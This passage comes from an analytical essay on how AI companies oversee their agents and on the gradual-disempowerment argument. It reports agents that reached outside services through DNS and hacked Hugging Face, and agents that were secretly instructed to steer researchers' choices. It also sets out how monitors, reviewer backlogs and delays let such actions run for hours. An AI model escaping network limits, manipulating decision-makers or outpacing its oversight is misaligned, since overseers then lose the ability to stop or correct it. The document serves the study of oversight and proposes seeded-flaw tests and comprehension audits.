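The agent doesn't wait for the 50 readings, so they aren't checkpoints either. Anthropic says these reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough to discover a bad tendency, but usually too late to stop a particular action. Anthropic also has a strong incentive not to make agents wait longer, because people are already a bottleneck. It reported in October that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

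### A fast monitor and a slow response

OpenAI has disclosed an incident in which people tried to stop an agent while it was working. The agent used DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, to reach a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

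The monitor flagged the agent, and a reviewer started promptly. But the agent had up to 168 minutes in all, 150 of them after the reviewer had started. Flagging the agent immediately would have saved at most 15 minutes. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. This response took five times as long, though it isn't clear whether that target applied at the time.

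The published timings don't explain the delay. The reviewer may have needed time to understand what the agent was doing, or to find someone with the authority to end an expensive run. Or she may have judged that the agent was doing no further harm. Depending on the reason, the remedy might be better summaries, clearer authority or no change. A control scheme depends on whoever reads a flag being able to stop the work, and a company can formally meet that condition even if stopping the work takes hours.

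It would be safer to pause the agent as soon as the monitor flags it and let the reviewer decide whether it can resume. But with 100,000 flags a week, Anthropic would be pausing an agent about every six seconds, and most of those pauses would presumably be false alarms. A monitor that blocks single actions, such as auto mode, leaves the agent free to look for another way to do the same thing.

People might also respond more slowly if many flags arrived at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. If people can review 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks.

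This calculation is less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic's monitors already produce 5,000 flags about every eight hours on average, and AI filters out nearly all of them. The backlog would take 100 weeks only if a person had to review all 5,000 and reviewers kept to their usual pace in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident. To finish in a week, reviewers would have to work 100 times as fast as usual, or the company would need 100 times as many of them. The company would more likely let AI resolve most of the flags, so an emergency could lead to more delegation just when people had most reason to distrust their agents.

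### A small share, carefully chosen

A defender of the companies could reply that the share of transcripts people read matters little if the monitors flag the right ones. Suppose that 20 of the 50 million transcripts in a week show something serious. If all 20 are among the 50 that people read, the company sees every serious case while reading one transcript in a million. If people read 50 at random instead, their chance of seeing any of the 20 would be about one in 50,000. Reading more at random would add almost nothing, so money spent on a better monitor would probably do more good.

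The companies have some evidence that their monitors choose well. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported as a problem, and others they had not. Anthropic's auto mode did far better than its human testers. But employees can report only what they notice, and they notice less as they stop reading code, so agreement with their reports becomes a weaker test of the monitor.

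There is also evidence that incidents get missed. US Representative Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that an April 2026 incident in one of the company's safety evaluations went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found another incident, from January, in those transcripts.

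Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that might involve internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 380 working years. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This supports both sides of the argument, because AI reviewers could do a job that people couldn't, but nobody had asked them to until another company's failure prompted the search.

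The failures may have come more from gaps in what the monitors covered than from poor judgments about what they did cover. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, notes that monitoring didn't reach all of Anthropic's agents. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. OpenAI likewise says it monitors "most" settings. Good selection doesn't help with the unmonitored uses, because the monitors never receive those transcripts.

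Pistillo and colleagues also reply that good selection is useful only if the human reviewers recognise what they are shown. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or of the human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Outsiders have tested some of the companies' monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

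The missing test could matter a great deal. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of serious cases, the automated filter passes on 90% of those, and a reviewer recognises half of what reaches her. The company then catches

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5%

of serious cases, even though its monitor catches 90%. If the reviewer recognised nearly everything, the total would be about 80%. Since nobody has measured how well reviewers do, we don't know which figure is closer.

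AI control researchers at Anthropic should probably do much better than those testers, because they read a small number of cases that other systems have already marked as suspicious. But they depend on AI to choose and summarise those cases, and a summary that left out the crucial step could mislead even an expert.

Companies could test their human reviewers by planting known flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch, as the handoff report proposes. The defender's argument depends on this review, which nobody has tested yet.

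### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators have so far done little to fill this gap, partly because they depend on what the companies let them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. METR had more access when it later examined the speed of research at Anthropic. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence in that assessment was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

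Disclosure of incidents is voluntary too. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that in September OpenAI set up a framework for publishing them, after journalists and researchers had revealed some incidents before the company did. OpenAI can still withhold others. We know about the 2.5-hour delay because OpenAI chose to publish it, which is to its credit, but we can't infer from one case how long such responses usually take.

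Even with full access, evaluators would probably have to delegate much of their reading to AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, and worried about whether the AI's account was accurate. Outside investigators may be more independent than a company's staff, but they have the same trouble reading that much text.

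### Decisions that people still make

People at these companies keep more control over decisions than over the work or its review. According to the handoff report, they still set the overall direction of research, and senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still decide whether to go ahead with major steps.

Agents have begun to make some of the smaller research decisions. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The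 result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices with people's, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It asked various Claude models what they would have done next, and another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results suggest why a busy researcher might start accepting Claude's suggestions, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong.

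A person can keep the formal power to decide and still have little influence on the outcome. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents advised people on research decisions after being secretly instructed to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents changed people's minds. Still, someone who approves a model's release after reading an AI's summary of an AI's safety tests may have less influence on the decision than their formal approval suggests.

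Pistillo and colleagues expect handoff to be complete soon. They say the companies expect this in 2027 or 2028, citing OpenAI and a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark. But a prediction that AI will be able to build its own successors doesn't quite imply that companies will let it do so without human approval. OpenAI has said a weaker form of self-improvement could happen while people remain involved. A company could automate all its research and still require a person to approve each new model.

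Companies have made few firm commitments about such a requirement, so it is harder to predict whether they will keep it. Anthropic told investors in November that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. It has not yet said which decisions.

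## Does control help if the models behave well but whole institutions depend on them?

An AI company that worries its reviewers are missing harmful actions can hire more reviewers or build a better monitor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a way of losing control in which there may be no harmful action to find. AI replaces people in business, culture and government because it does the work better or more cheaply. Each system does what its owner asks, but people still end up with little influence over the institutions they live under.

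Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential risk because they think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. Even the much weaker claim that people could lose influence over institutions whose AI never disobeys anyone would be a problem for control research.

### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states today mostly produce things people want. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't run without people, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may well matter more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

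AI could remove the second reason. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves much less other work for people to do.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. If AI does the work, labour's share of income shrinks, and so does the share of production aimed at households. People may not get poorer at first. Suppose they receive 60 out of an economy of 100, and AI then makes the economy ten times as large while their share falls to 10%. They now have 100, two-thirds more than before, but their spending guides only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.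 In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

Suppose a developer monitors every agent involved in this. One agent chooses the cheaper of two suppliers, and another recommends investing in a data centre instead of a chain of bakeries. The companies were entitled to make both choices, and each choice of this kind would still be permissible if agents made ten million of them.

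In culture, the argument is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume much of what circulates, an idea can spread without doing people any good. An early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies later adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

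The argument depends mainly on AI behavior that would not be grounds for blocking, such as writing a good song or being a patient friend to someone lonely. Sydney was sometimes hostile and manipulative, and a monitor might have caught that.

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would be in a similar position. If AI also did the work of soldiers and officials, the government would need fewer people who can refuse an order or use their discretion when a rule is too harsh. The AI's log would contain draft regulations, tax calculations and briefings a minister had requested. A monitor would be more likely to flag the AI for refusing to write these than for writing them.

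### When one institution tries to rescue another

If the economy no longer needed workers, a healthy state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, so the payments would move the problem from the economy to the state.

Influence can also spread in the wrong direction. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it and pay to make dependence on it seem normal, much as the tobacco industry spent decades shaping policy and culture. Anyone who resists this dependence also faces competitors who don't, as in the example of the two booking firms that both dropped review.

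This can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". The harm comes from the combined decisions of many operators, and a developer's logs cover only its own customers. The logs could still help with measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised, and developers presumably hold some of this data. But if a monitor detected a rise in these numbers, it would have no particular action to block.

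This argument is about incentives and is supported mostly by historical comparisons, not all of which favour it. In a rentier state, for example, ordinary citizens may have little influence, but other people still govern.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes this objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He argues that people will still own companies and data centres after their labour has lost its value. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the wages heavily.

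Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies would let humans lose power. There are a few dozen of them, which is few enough to reach an agreement, and if AI is well aligned, they will have truthful advisers to warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

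*Gradual Disempowerment* answers that ownership is worth only what a state will enforce. People who live on dividends instead of wages can't work to recover what they lose, so they would depend entirely on the state to protect their property, just as it came to need them less. The paper adds that culture shapes what people want, so having the money doesn't determine who decides how to spend it.

They also argue that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it, and they lost much of it through civil war and revolution.

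Davidson seems to have the stronger argument that some humans would keep power. But he expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and he accepts that markets and culture could disempower the rest without anyone setting out to seize power. A control scheme wouldn't prevent this outcome any better, because paying dividends to shareholders is also a permitted action.

Control might help more with a version of this scenario that Davidson finds plausible, in which AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. It flatters its users and plays down long-term risks, and people prefer it to more honest systems. A monitor could look for flattery and misleading advice, but only if the operator wanted to catch behavior that attracts customers.

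### A loyal AI for each person

Perhaps everyone could have an AI to look after their interests. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models, so that those companies can adapt the models to different users' interests. People would then not have to rely on the developer's idea of what is good for them.

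*Gradual Disempowerment* itself recommends developing AI delegates of this kind. But Kulveit argues in a later post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, that they would help only slightly, because companies and states would also have AI representatives and could pay for stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers than her own, but they are still people, and she might outwit them. Her chances would be worse if she relied on a cheap AI assistant and the company used a model with far more computing power.

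Companies would also find it easier to coordinate than individuals would, because all of a company's AI systems can share information and pursue one aim, while a million personal representatives would serve clients who disagree. Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

This answer is plausible but untested. Kulveit says it isn't clear how differences in cognitive power would affect the bargains that AI systems strike. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate, but a lack of funding reduced the work to almost nothing. One commenter on the post replies that representatives whose clients share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Another proposes that the government give each citizen an equally powerful AI and have them all debate in a kind of parliament. That would remove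 the inequality only if the state wanted its citizens to be that strong.

### Would AI that accepts correction be enough?

Some alignment researchers reply that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, would prevent gradual disempowerment. They mean a strong kind of corrigibility, in which the AI works as an extension of its user, more like an artificial limb than a chauffeur. If people stayed in charge of everything their AI did, it's hard to see how they could gradually lose power.

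*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even perfectly loyal AI might not solve problems of collective action. Several countries could each have an AI diplomat that does exactly what its government wants, and still end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. One of its authors says he isn't certain. He thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, which nobody knows.

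Two further difficulties don't depend on how that turns out. First, a ministry's corrigible AI would presumably accept correction from the ministry, not from the citizens it makes decisions about. Second, somebody has to notice that a correction is needed. AI that worked as an extension of its user might help her notice, but researchers are still working out what corrigibility in this sense means, and nobody has a technical plan for building it.

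### Did institutions serve people in the first place?

Other critics, including some who otherwise agree with the argument, think it is too generous to existing institutions. They say companies and bureaucracies often ignore the people they are meant to serve and did so long before AI, and if so, there is less to lose.

Kulveit and colleagues claim in a footnote only that some mechanisms now keep institutions partly aligned with what people want, and that AI threatens those mechanisms. They don't claim that institutions are just or that they satisfy people completely. Their argument is about a decline, so it doesn't depend on institutions being well aligned now. Even very bad governments have needed people to run them, which has put some limit on how badly they could treat everyone.

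If the critics are right that some institutions already reward harmful results, one step of the argument gets stronger, because AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. But the criticism also weakens the proposed remedies, since a state that already neglects its citizens is a poor choice to protect them from AI.

### Steering the institution instead of the AI

All of these replies concern who controls or owns the AI. Chin and colleagues instead ask whether people can still get what they want from the systems they depend on, whether or not they control the AI inside them. Their analogy is a farmer who controls his farm but goes hungry after a great harvest because he can't cook.

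Control in this sense requires attainable goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and parts whose own goals fit those of the whole. It also needs requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Any of these can fail while the AI does exactly what it was built to do. For example, the people in charge might rely on measurements that arrive too late, or they might see a problem clearly but be unable to act fast enough.

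Under the framework, people could also supervise hardly any of an AI's actions and still be in control, if they could tell when the results were wrong and get different ones. Talk of controlling AI tends to obscure this good outcome. Whether an institution can notice and correct bad results is a better question than whether its AI obeys, but it's harder to answer. A monitor can check an action against a rule, but logs don't show whether an organisation could do something it hasn't tried.

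### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of disempowerment in practice, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a privacy-preserving tool. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show what the user did next, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its words unchanged. A few later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

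Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which someone's picture of reality could be seriously distorted, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, which would be fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. However, this trend comes from a separate set of conversations that users chose to give feedback on. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The kind of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. This fits the idea that people choose some of their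 disempowerment, and it is a warning to companies that train AI on what users like in the moment.

The study has limited bearing on institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. They reason that if those teams win work while producing results that don't reflect their human members' values, more and more important work will stop reflecting human values. But the study doesn't test this. An organisation may catch an employee's distorted judgement before it does damage, and it can also become dependent on AI without anyone's judgement being distorted.

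Their treatment of lost skills is more directly useful. They consider losing a skill disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By that standard, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

### A benefits office where nothing goes wrong

Suppose a benefits office decides 2,000 disability claims a week. It used to employ 80 caseworkers, who decided 25 claims each. Now an AI reads the medical evidence, applies the rules and writes the decisions, and ten caseworkers sign 200 each. The AI gets 99% of claims right, compared with 95% for the caseworkers. The developer's monitor checks everything the AI does and has never flagged it for opening the wrong file or ignoring an instruction.

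In many ways this is a better office. It makes 20 wrong decisions a week instead of 100, so it wrongly refuses fewer claimants, and it gives them answers sooner. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to well-aligned AI.

Suppose the office's ten caseworkers all used to decide claims by hand, and 15% of those still there leave each year. About four are left after five years and two after ten, all badly out of practice. The newcomers have only ever signed off on decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to stop investing in human skills that AI is about to replace, so the office probably won't train the newcomers to decide claims themselves, and eventually nobody there will be able to do it unaided.

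Some of the lost skills, such as calculating a payment by hand, are no longer needed, but the office still needs someone who can tell whether a refusal is right. When a claimant appeals, the caseworker asks the AI to explain its decision, finds the explanation convincing because she has nothing to compare it with, and signs again. By the measure in *Who's in Charge?*, she is usually not disempowered, because she believes the decision is correct and 99 times out of 100 it is.

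Then parliament changes the rules for illnesses that come and go. The office still reports 99% accuracy, but it measured that years ago by comparing the AI's decisions with those of experienced caseworkers. No one on the staff can make that comparison for the new rules. The monitor can confirm that the AI followed its instructions, but not that those instructions capture what parliament meant.

The office can also still switch the AI off. But even with their old skills, ten caseworkers could decide only 250 claims a week, so the queue would grow by 1,750 people a week and reach 7,000 after a month. The managers would therefore need an extraordinary reason to switch the AI off, and they would have to accept almost any price rise from its supplier.

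*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models institutions in this position. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to exercise it, and below a certain threshold rebuilding that ability costs more than the institution will rationally pay. In the simulation, institutions reach this threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These numbers come from a theoretical model without field data, so they are not a forecast for any real office. But the threshold is believable, because the benefits office would have to hire and train dozens of people to do work that the AI already does better.

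In Chin and colleagues' terms, ministers can still set the office's goals, and the AI's goals fit theirs. But the office can no longer sense for itself whether its decisions are right, and it has too little capacity to respond if they aren't. Unlike the booking team's managers, the office's managers may sincerely want oversight. A control scheme should work best when the model behaves well and the operator is willing, as is the case here. The scheme has worked, but it has no effect on what the staff are able to do.

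Now suppose the ministry needs to save money and tells the office to read one of its rules as strictly as possible. Eighty caseworkers who met claimants every day might have objected, gone to the press or quietly given people the benefit of the doubt. Such discretion also lets in prejudice and favouritism, but it was one way the office depended on people who could see how it was treating claimants. The AI applies the stricter reading to all 2,000 claims from the first morning. If it quietly softened the rule instead, the monitor would correctly flag it for disobedience, because people don't want an AI that decides for itself which laws to follow.

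## How can an organisation test whether its human oversight still works?

Most organisations that require human approval can count the approvals, but the count is weak evidence of oversight. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer who sees 1,000 requests a month will refuse only about one more than a reviewer who approves everything unread, and the difference shrinks as the AI improves. If refusals fall over time, the AI may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

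Counting reviews has the same weakness. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The researchers compared early 2024, before they could detect any use of coding agents, with October 2025 to June 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals.

| | Changes that a person reviewed | Comments per 1,000 lines | Average length of a reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
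|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 77% | 4.1 | 347 lines | 1.4 |
| June 2026, no AI use detected | 79% | 1.8 | 603 lines | 1.1 |
| June 2026, AI use detected | 71% | 1.4 | 772 lines | 1.1 |

The share of changes reviewed is almost the same in the first two rows, so tracking only that share would miss that comments per line fell by more than half. Most of that fall comes from longer changes, and some of the extra lines may be in generated files, which the study counted. Reviewers are writing slightly fewer comments on much longer changes, which doesn't necessarily mean they have become careless.

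These rows exclude 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%. Much of the drop therefore comes from a change in which repositories the study covered.

Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as clues about where to look. Neither steady nor falling figures prove whether people still understand the code. To find out, an organisation has to see how its reviewers handle a flaw, or ask them to explain the work.

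### Planting flaws

In a seeded-flaw test, an organisation plants known errors in real work and counts how many its reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of their agents' activity. The companies would then report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Ten land in work that no monitor covers, the monitors flag 81 of the other 90, and human reviewers recognise 54 of those. The miss rate is 46%. The company should also record where it missed each flaw, because it needs wider coverage to address ten of the misses, better monitors to address nine and better human review to address 27.

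Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked in much the same way. Nobody has yet published a similar test of the company's own safety reviewers, and it would be slow because they read only about 50 transcripts a week. If five each week contained planted flaws, the company would have 100 results after 20 weeks. If reviewers caught half, their true detection rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. That estimate would be precise enough to tell good review from bad, but would take too long to produce to reveal a sudden decline promptly.

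Planting flaws can also give reviewers a reason to keep reading, so Yin and colleagues recommended it for work where the AI rarely fails. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the organisation plants a flaw in one of every 100, a reviewer would see about 100 planted flaws for each real one.

US airports have tested their screeners with planted threats for years. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real passengers' bags. This measures how many threats the screeners spot, keeps them attentive and gives them practice with items they rarely see. Managers check the results every month, and a screener who scores below a target must take remedial training. Similarly, according to Pistillo and colleagues, clinical laboratories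 must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

Planting a flaw in software is riskier than projecting a picture of a gun. If reviewers miss a planted backdoor, someone has to remove it before it reaches customers, so the organisation must keep track of every flaw it plants.

The test also needs someone who knows the right answer. The benefits office, where ten caseworkers sign 2,000 AI decisions a week, could slip in 20 decisions it knows are wrong. If the caseworkers signed 19 of them, the managers would learn that the signatures were nearly worthless as a check, even though the AI is right 99% of the time. But once parliament has changed the rules and nobody on the staff can judge a claim unaided, the office can no longer write test decisions that it can be sure are wrong. It would have to start testing while it still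 had experienced caseworkers, or bring in outside experts.

### When people suspect a test

People act differently when they think someone is testing them, so Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded-flaw tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. A low score is therefore alarming, and a high score is better read as an upper limit on the share of flaws reviewers ordinarily catch.

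Tests are hard to keep secret. The TSA also sends testers through checkpoints with hidden threat items, and GAO reported in 2019 that some testers had repeatedly tested the same airports, which made screeners more likely to recognise them. The TSA's inspection office has since barred testers from returning to an airport within a set period, but the airport's security director and the local police still know when testing is about to begin. An AI company would have a similar problem, since its security staff would need to know that a backdoor was a test, and its review team may be small enough for word of the test to spread quickly.

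### Who would keep planting flaws?

The operator would normally have to employ someone to write realistic flaws and set aside some of its reviewers' time for the test. This takes little work compared with reading everything. But an operator under pressure could stop testing without anyone outside the organisation noticing, and a bad result would give it a reason to do so.

The TSA's experience suggests that even a required test can deteriorate. HSToday quotes GAO's finding that airports' reports of their X-ray results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. Incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading caused the gaps. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete results and has since marked the recommendation as implemented.

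Acting on the results is harder than collecting them. At eight of the ten airports that GAO contacted, staff said they sometimes didn't have enough screeners both to run the checkpoints and to complete the required training. Defense Daily reports that TSA inspectors had submitted nine security vulnerabilities for repair since 2015, and that the agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. GAO told Congress that the TSA's parent department later accepted a recommendation to set time frames for steps such as naming someone to lead the work on each vulnerability. Even so, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives complained at a hearing that warnings had been "languishing for years".

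GAO explains that US law bars screeners who fail a covert test from that screening task until they complete remedial training. The agency's managers can't waive this rule just because the queue is long. The rule is easier to follow with a large workforce, though. If an AI company had four safety reviewers and suspended one, the other three would each have a third more to read.

### Delays, reserved decisions and bad proposals

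A reviewer who recognises a problem still has to stop it in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the remedy as the sum of three delays: how long a monitor takes to flag the action, how long a person then takes to look at it, and how long someone then takes to fix the problem. In the OpenAI incident where an agent reached an outside chatbot, the third delay was by far the longest. A sudden increase in the total could also warn a government that a company's reviewers are overwhelmed.

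A company can shorten these delays by letting AI resolve the flags, so it would appear to improve as it delegated more. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately the flags that AI resolves without human review. The average also leaves out problems that nobody notices. Measuring the delays takes little extra work, since companies' systems presumably record most of these times already, so a company under pressure would have less reason to stop measuring the delays than to stop publishing them.

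They also propose that companies publish a list of non-delegable decisions, which a rule reserves for a human. Their examples include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents. The last example matters most for voluntary delegation because it covers the decision to drop other checkpoints. A company would also describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. But a list is easy to publish, a company can shorten it later, and a person can sign a reserved decision without thinking about it.

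To check for this, a company could plant flawed proposals among the ones its agents submit for these decisions, and measure how often people reject them. It would have to count rejections of sound proposals too, since a committee that rejected everything would otherwise score 100%. A bigger difficulty is that major decisions are rare. If a safety committee makes 20 in a year, adding five flawed proposals would make a fifth of its agenda fake, and missing one would lower its score by 20 percentage points. The people being tested are also senior enough to cancel the test, and an operator under pressure would probably drop it before any of the others.

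Two further measures concern who sets the direction of research. Companies would report how autonomously AI works on each type of task, because a company-wide average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every step. They would also report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking permission. These figures show how much a company has delegated, but not whether its staff still understand what the agents are doing.

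### Asking staff to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that understanding directly, through comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company must hold back anything that depends on the work until they can. An audit would work roughly as follows:

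1. Auditors with the expertise of the company's own specialists join it for several months and learn its systems as new employees would.
2. They follow its code, experiments and planned releases, and choose what to audit. They pick some contributions at random and others because these are important or show warning signs. A contribution might be a new training recipe that took hundreds of agent runs.
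3. They study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer.
5. They grade the team's understanding and write a report. The team can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

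At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, and the answers should reflect what the team understood when it gave approval. The team needs to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers across the field have trouble with that.

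A team passes if it has an acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. If it has a gap in a less important area, it passes conditionally and gets a deadline for closing the gap. A serious gap in an important area is a failure and pauses every dependent release, including internal use. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no discipline, so they should be less inclined to hide what they don't know.

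Two invented cases illustrate the difference between passing and failing. In the first, a team has built a tool that tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. Agents wrote about 70% of its code, and a person reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well but wrongly says that the tool excludes any test that stops early. The tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests, so a version with an unfinished test could be promoted. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the oversight check.

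In the other case, an engineer saw a strange benchmark result, ran the test again and reported the second result without finding the cause of the first. The engineer's reasoning was weak, but they knew what had happened and could discuss it, so the team passes. A company could therefore use an audit to check whether its staff know what they are deciding about, but not whether they make good decisions.

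### How many audits are enough?

Suppose the auditors choose contributions at random, and a share f of them would fail. One audit finds no failure with probability 1 − f. If the results are independent, n audits all find no failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 25%, 16 audits fall just short of a 99% chance (98.998%), and 17 exceed it. The same formula gives the rest of the table that Bodkin and colleagues publish:

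| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

So a modest number of audits would expose a company that had lost track of a quarter of its work, but noticing the problem early would take many more. The table's figures also hold only if auditors never miss a gap. If they miss half, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and a 99% chance of detection takes 35 audits instead of 17.

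A single failure is weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. Even if only 5% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues treat a failure as a reason for closer scrutiny, which seems right.

### The price of a failed audit

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is roughly 45 hours per audit for the auditors and seven for the company, which is trivial for a business of that size. Delaying a release would hurt the company more, especially because the delay would come when it had a model ready and a rival close behind.

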